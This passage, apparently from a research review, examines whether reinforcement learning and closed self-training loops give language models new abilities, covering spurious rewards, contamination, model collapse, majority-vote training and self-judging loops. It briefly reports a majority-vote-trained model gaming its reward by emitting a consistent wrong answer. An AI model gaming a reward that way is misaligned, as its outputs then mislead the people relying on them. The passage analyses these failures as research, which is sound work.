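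Learning can also spread to cases where the model has never succeeded. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other kinds to try the other tool after repeated failure. Pass@k measures the base model one problem at a time, so it cannot predict such a gain.

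Researchers disagree about how far this extends to combining separate skills. Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that a model trained to reach a target number by arithmetic also wrote expressions in forms that were absent from its training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from chains of two subproblems to chains of three to five only if the model had first seen examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, training produced no improvement, although the model could solve the parts separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on single operations does not reliably carry over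 to sequences of them.

The experiment with letter strings suggests a reason for the disagreement. Abdulsalam and colleagues included about the same number of shortening steps in two models' original training, but one model's data had more of them in unbroken sequences. That model developed more shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Training on the separate steps seems not to be enough if the data rarely shows one following another.

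### Gains that do not come from the reward

A higher score after training may not come from the reward's information about which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that some models improved even when the rewards were random or wrong.

A random reward contains no information about the right answer. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the increases and decreases it causes in any response's probability cancel out on average. But practical algorithms limit how far each update can move a token's probability, and such limits can make the model favour what it already tends to write. If its usual method is good, accuracy rises, as it does with sharpening.

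Rewarding wrong answers can also raise a model's score in another way. Suppose a model works out the right answer to 70% of problems but puts it in the required format only half the time, so it scores 35%. Any reward that requires the correct format may teach the model to use it, even if the reward is for matching a wrong answer key. If the model then always uses the format and its reasoning stays the same, its score on the real test doubles to 70%.

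Something similar may have contributed to one of the largest gains in the study by Yue and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B's single-try accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4% in 150 training steps, while its pass@256 rose only from 96.2% to 97.2%. Yue and colleagues had given the base model no examples of the expected format, and they note that base models often produce unformatted or nonsensical responses without them.

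A model trained with a reward that doesn't use the correct answers is a better baseline than the untrained model. Mittal and colleagues rewarded two models for the probability of their own responses, scored at a fixed length. This raised the models' accuracy, but by less than rewarding correct answers did. Only the difference between the two gains is evidence that the answer key helped.

### Answers the model may have read

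Benchmark problems and their solutions often circulate on the internet and can end up in the training text that developers collect there. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this contamination among the main weaknesses of reasoning tests.

Contamination can bias comparisons between base and trained models in either direction. If a base model recalls a published solution in 1% of its tries, its pass@256 on that problem is 92%, even if it could never have solved the problem without recall. This makes the base model look more capable than it is at large k, which favours the conclusion that training added nothing. Reinforcement learning can also make the recalled solution the model's usual answer, which looks like better reasoning on a single try.

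Training on invented material avoids most of this difficulty. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on questions about rule-generated fictional worlds that share no facts with the real one. The models also got better at real-world questions that require combining several facts. The fictional worlds could not have supplied those facts, so the improvement must come from how the models used facts they already knew or were given in the prompt.

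### What a test of new knowledge would have to control

A convincing test would need to rule out all these explanations at once:

- **Reach:** The researchers should fix the number of tries, the length limit and the sampling temperature beforehand, and report which problems each model gained and lost. The base model should get examples of the required format and the best available sampling method, such as power sampling.
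- **Reward:** Further copies of the base model should train for just as long with random rewards and with self-rewards.
- **Contamination:** The problems should be newly invented, ideally for a model whose entire training data is known.
- **Reasoning:** Someone, or a proof checker, should examine the steps as well as the final answer.
- **Chance:** Several runs are necessary, since in the key-and-hammer experiments identical settings could produce complete success or none.

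The researchers would also have to list everything that went into the training loop. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training raised pass@256 above the base model's level with guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. Both results show that training can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but part of the new ability may have come from the teacher or the stronger model.

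Even a test with all these controls would show only that a model had learned to use something its data already implied. To test for knowledge the data lacked, researchers could toss a coin 1,000 times after the base model's training has ended, keep the results out of the loop, and ask the final model for each result. The model should get about 500 right. If it reliably got 600, they should check whether the results had leaked into the loop.

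## What happens when a closed loop runs for many rounds

A round of self-training can make a model more accurate, but the updated model then generates the next round's training data. Losses and mistakes can therefore add up, even if no single round does much harm.

### How rare items disappear by chance

An urn holds 100 balls, each a different colour. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and does this 100 times. She fills a second urn with 100 balls in the colours she noted, then fills a third from the second in the same way, and so on. Each colour has a 37% chance of never coming up in the first 100 draws (0.99^100), so the second urn has about 63 colours on average. After ten rounds about 16 colours are left, and after roughly 200 rounds only one is left.

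No colour has an advantage, and the expected share of each stays at 1%. Colours disappear because a colour that isn't drawn in one round can't be drawn in any later round. Common colours last longer. A colour with ten balls out of 100 has about one chance in 38,000 of vanishing in the next round.

Loss is less permanent in a language model than in the urn, because the model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. But if a fact turns up in one generated document in a million, a batch of a million documents will miss it 37% of the time, and the next model will have no example of it to learn from. Rare content disappears even faster if the loop also favours probable outputs.

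### Model collapse and the original data

According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the rare parts of the original distribution disappear and that what the models have learned drifts towards a degenerate version of it.

*Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models* (Herel and Mikolov, 2024) describes an extreme case. Herel and Mikolov had GPT-2 write a short passage, updated its parameters on that passage, and repeated the process. After 50 updates the text was still readable but had begun to repeat itself. After 100 it consisted largely of variations on one sentence about a "final" release, and they stopped the run at 133. GPT-2 had become almost perfect at predicting its own output and worse at predicting text written by people. Larger versions of GPT-2 tended to collapse sooner.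 Each update used only one passage, which is a very small sample of the model's output, so the speed of this collapse is weak evidence about loops that use large batches.

In these loops, each model's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models avoid collapse if the generated data instead accumulates alongside the original data.

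Suppose the urn keeps its original 100 balls, and each round adds 100 copies of balls drawn from the whole collection. No colour can vanish, because the originals stay. The shares still shift, but by less each round, since the first new batch makes up half of the collection, the next a third, and the next a quarter. The expected squared change in a colour's share therefore never exceeds 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 0.64, times the change from refilling the urn once. If each new urn replaces the last instead, the expected squared change keeps growing until only one colour is left.

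*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that a model trained on accumulated data still ends up worse than one trained purely on real data. According to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), later researchers have argued that the severity of model collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

Another remedy is to add fresh real data in every round, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes, but then the loop is not closed. A loop that keeps the original data may not be closed either, because that data can contain facts the base model never retained.

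### Three rounds with a larger model

Early studies of collapse mostly used small models. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OLMo-2, an open family of language models whose training text is public. In each round, a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters wrote a billion tokens and trained on them. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, common sense and reading for models that wrote without a prompt.

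| Training text | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Own text, one round | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Own text, two rounds | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| Own text, three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| A billion tokens of OLMo-2's second-stage training text | 60.6 | 65.3 |

The decline is steady but much slower than GPT-2's. The last row shows that extra training alone did not cause it. Starting each document with a few words from the original corpus did not prevent it, and neither did keeping only the text that was most, least or moderately predictable to the model.

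The text got worse faster than the scores did. GPT-4o rated the original corpus above the 7B model's unprompted writing in 86% of comparisons after one round and in 98% after three.

Loss of variety may not be the main reason the scores fell. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent link with the test scores. However, an average similarity score could easily miss the loss of individual facts. The 7B model's largest fall was on a test of factual questions, from 29.0 to 26.0, which fits such a loss, but the 13B model's largest fall was on a reading test.

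Nakamura and colleagues conclude that self-improvement probably succeeds because of pipelines in which people "inject external intelligence". Their experiments do not establish this, because they tested only loops that kept every output or filtered outputs by predictability. Sharpening shows that a model can also gain by selecting among its own answers.

### Training on a majority vote

In mathematics, a closed loop can select answers by majority vote. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning rewards every solution that ends in the most common answer.

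*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for majority voting. If each solution is independently right with a probability above one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of solutions grows. A lower probability can be enough if the mistakes are spread across many different answers. For example, a right answer with a probability of 30% will almost always be the most common answer in a large sample if no wrong answer has a probability above 5%.

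The same arithmetic can also make the right answer less likely. In this example, each question has only two plausible answers, nine samples vote at a time, and the next model gives each answer as often as that answer won the vote. The table shows the probability of the right answer over successive rounds for two such questions.

| Round | Right answer starts ahead | Right answer starts behind |
|---|---|---|
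| Start | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If a model's most likely answer were initially right on half of a test's questions and wrong on the other half, its majority-vote score would stay at 50% in every round while its agreement with itself rose to nearly 100%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start converges to 1 as training continues, whether or not that answer is right.

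If the right answer starts as the most common answer on most questions, accuracy should therefore rise and then level off, but in practice it can fall a long way. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own majority answers to competition problems and tested it on three other problem sets. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as the base model, but its performance could collapse with longer training.

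The fall probably happens because all questions share the same parameters, which the table above does not show. The reward depends only on agreement, so a model that answered "1" to every problem would earn the full reward without doing any mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a collapse of this type, in which the model learned to put a wrong but consistent answer in the final answer box while the reasoning before it stayed largely intact. Its scores on programming and general knowledge were similar before and after the collapse. Much of the model's ability seems to have survived, although the model no longer used it to answer mathematics problems.

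Shafayat and colleagues could preserve the model's peak performance by stopping training early, but they needed a small external set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

Some reports describe improvement rather than collapse. In *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own mathematics questions, remove near-duplicates and label the rest by majority vote. Fine-tuning on the results improved its reasoning and preserved its general performance. A model that improves after training on one such dataset could still decline later, since the runs that collapsed also improved at first. As of October 2026, the conditions under which training without labels works are still unsettled, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026).

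### Fifteen rounds of R-Zero and similar loops

R-Zero also lets the model write the questions, using one copy as a questioner and another as a solver. If a share p of the solver's answers agrees with the majority, the questioner's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|,

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. The reward is highest when p is one half, and the solver trains only on questions near that level.

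This keeps the questions from becoming too easy, but it also selects the ones where the vote is least reliable. If the solver's probabilities match how often it is right, a majority answer with half the votes is wrong about half the time.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero and five other methods for 15 rounds, all starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. The figures are percentages of correct answers on mathematics problems kept out of training.

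| Method | Best accuracy | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 43.0 | 4 | 28.9 |
| STaR | 45.4 | 9 | 36.4 |
| SPIN | 47.6 | 7 | 37.4 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 | 9 | 41.6 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 | 9 | 44.3 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 | 8 | 45.5 |

The paper is inconsistent about which method produced the run that peaked at round 4. Its opening analysis calls that run R-Zero, but an appendix describes it as a plain loop that the researchers built and lists R-Zero separately, with a peak at round 9. The appendix is more detailed and is probably right, in which case R-Zero improved for longer and lost much less accuracy. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because another table gives the untrained model 68% on a standard set of the same kind of problems.

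According to the appendix, the plain loop checked its answers against an answer key, so it was not closed. Absolute Zero checks its answers with a program interpreter. Both still declined over many rounds, so a decline does not by itself show that a loop lacks outside information.

Wang and colleagues found that the plain loop narrowed the range of correct solutions the model produced. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems and counted the distinct correct ones. The average fell from 2.6 per problem at round 4 to 1.4 at round 15. The share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, so the model could no longer solve some problems within eight attempts. Their explanation is that a model that has absorbed everything in its own output keeps training on what it already tends to write, which pushes out less common correct solutions.

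The measure of new content, which compares each round's text with the previous round's, gave early warning of the decline in accuracy. In all six runs, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after round 15 and 47.2% at each run's best round. This rule avoided about 90% of the preventable loss without checking any output against correct answers.

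### When the judge drifts

A loop may also retrain the model that judges the answers. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on its own verdicts, and it became stricter in every round. Each version still gave plausible criticisms, so someone who read only one round's verdicts would have seen nothing wrong.

Small changes between versions of the judge can add up to a large drift. If every version rejects a tenth of what the previous one accepted, the twentieth accepts only 12% of what the original did. Comparing each version with the original judge, or testing it on a few fixed examples, would reveal this drift, which is easy to miss when each version is compared only with the previous one.

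Li and colleagues mention the experiment as part of ongoing work and give no figures, so their result shows that a judge can drift, but not how often or how fast. They recommend keeping the judge fixed, which prevents drift but also stops the judge from improving, as it sometimes does in a closed loop.

### A controlled test with logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, compares the results of a closed loop with those of the same training on correct labels. It uses puzzles about people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says of herself and Bob, "We are both knaves." A knight could not say this, so Ann is a knave. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob is a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with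 more people are harder.

The main experiments used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A round of the simplest closed method had four steps:

1. The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle.
2. The same model, with different instructions, judged every solution 16 times.
3. A solution counted as correct if at least 60% of the verdicts were positive and as wrong if at least 60% were negative. The researchers discarded the rest.
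4. Training made the accepted solutions more probable relative to the rejected ones, while keeping the model close to its previous version.

In the comparison runs, the labels came from the known solutions instead of the model's verdicts. The first stage always used puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the 4-billion-parameter model solved on a single attempt.

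| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 31.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One closed round | 70.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| Three closed rounds | 75.2 | 49.6 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Two closed stages, the second with 4–5 people | 76.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One round with true labels | 78.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Two stages with true labels, the second with 4–5 people | 84.2 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

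The best closed run gained 13.8 points, about three fifths of the 22.3 points gained by the best run with true labels. The closed-loop model also got better at puzzles larger than any it had practised on.

Most of the gain came from the first round. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for the third round, and only one improved on the second round's 43.3%. The other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%. The 44.8% is also the best result from four thresholds, so it slightly overstates the closed loop's performance.

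After one closed round, a second closed round on the same puzzles reached 43.3%, while a second round with true labels reached 53.2%. The puzzles were therefore still useful for training, and the model's own labels limited its progress. On a sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the untrained model accepted 26 of the correct ones and 21 of the wrong ones. When it accepted one solution and rejected another, and exactly one of them was correct, it had accepted the correct one only about 60% of the time.

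Training on such weak labels still helped, presumably because the errors partly cancelled out over many pairs. It also made the model a more accurate judge, unlike the one that Li and colleagues describe. After one round, the model accepted 31 of the 50 correct solutions and only 9 of the 50 wrong ones, but a single round leaves little time for drift.

The order of the stages also mattered. A closed stage on the easy puzzles followed by true labels on the harder ones reached 53.3%, matching true labels throughout. True labels first and a closed stage second reached 48.0% at best. A closed loop seems able to replace labels while the model already solves most of the problems, but it is a poor substitute once the problems get hard.

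In the study's fourth method, the judge critiques a solution and the model revises it. If the judge rejects the original but accepts the revision, the two become a training pair. The table compares this method with one round of training on true labels, again by the percentage of all puzzles solved.

| Model size | Untrained | Revision, closed | One round with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
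| 4 billion parameters | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The largest model nearly matched training with true labels. Revision appears to help only models above a certain level of ability. In 100 test cases, the 4-billion model's revisions corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones, whereas the smallest model spoiled about as many as it corrected. However, training with true labels could achieve more than 53.6%. A second stage of it gave the 4-billion model almost seven more points, and Qi and colleagues report no such stage for the 12-billion model. The closed loop may therefore have matched only the first part of the gain from true labels.

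More training also did little to extend the range of puzzles the model could solve at all. Over three closed rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. Qi and colleagues take this as support for the view that closed loops sharpen a model, meaning that they make it more reliable at what it can already do.

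The gains were smaller in other experiments. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.3% to 19.4% in a closed loop, and to 30.6% with true labels. When the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on its own judgements of general reasoning problems, its score on the MATH500 competition problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. Doubling the generated data from 20,000 to 40,000 pairs improved results little further and lowered two of the scores.

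### Addition with ever longer numbers

A closed loop can also take a model far beyond the problems it was first trained on. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained transformers on short problems, then repeatedly had them answer somewhat harder ones and trained them on those answers. The transformers learned to add numbers far longer than any in their original training data. The method also worked for copying strings and solving mazes, and performance could improve exponentially over the rounds.

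The loop worked most reliably on copying and *reverse addition*, in which the network writes the digits of the result from last to first. For 58 + 67 = 125, it writes 5, then 2, then 1. Each new digit depends only on two digits of the question and a carry from the step before, so a longer sum just repeats the same kind of step more times. A network that has mastered sums of one length may therefore get nearly all sums of the next length right before it has trained on any.

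That high starting accuracy matters because errors can multiply. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong in the first round and that share doubles every round, about half are wrong after nine more rounds. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, and found that even weak verification can overcome it. With a filter that removes 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the share of wrong labels would instead fall by more than half each round (2 × 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44). In this example, a filter that removes 10% of the right answers would stop the avalanche if it also removed more than about 55% of the wrong ones.

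Whether a filter adds knowledge depends on where the filter comes from. Training worked on reverse addition and copying without any explicit filtering, so no filter can have supplied those answers. Filtering by agreement among the model's own answers would also add nothing from outside. A rule that a person writes, such as that a sum cannot have fewer digits than the larger number being added, adds a little information about arithmetic, but far less than an answer key. The researchers mainly contributed the sequence of problems, which kept each step small.

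The knights and knaves puzzles lacked most of these advantages. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved only 31% of the puzzles with four or five people and 10% of those with six to eight, so a loop that moved on to larger puzzles would have produced many wrong solutions, with only a weak judge to reject them. Adding a person also multiplies the number of possible combinations, whereas adding a digit to a sum adds one more routine step.

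Even in addition, the short examples did not determine the answers to the long ones. A network could fit every sum of up to ten digits and still follow a rule that ignores the eleventh. The loop succeeded because these networks, trained on numbers written this way, tended to extend the pattern correctly. If they had extended it wrongly, their answers could have been just as consistent, and without a filter they would have trained on those answers in the next round.
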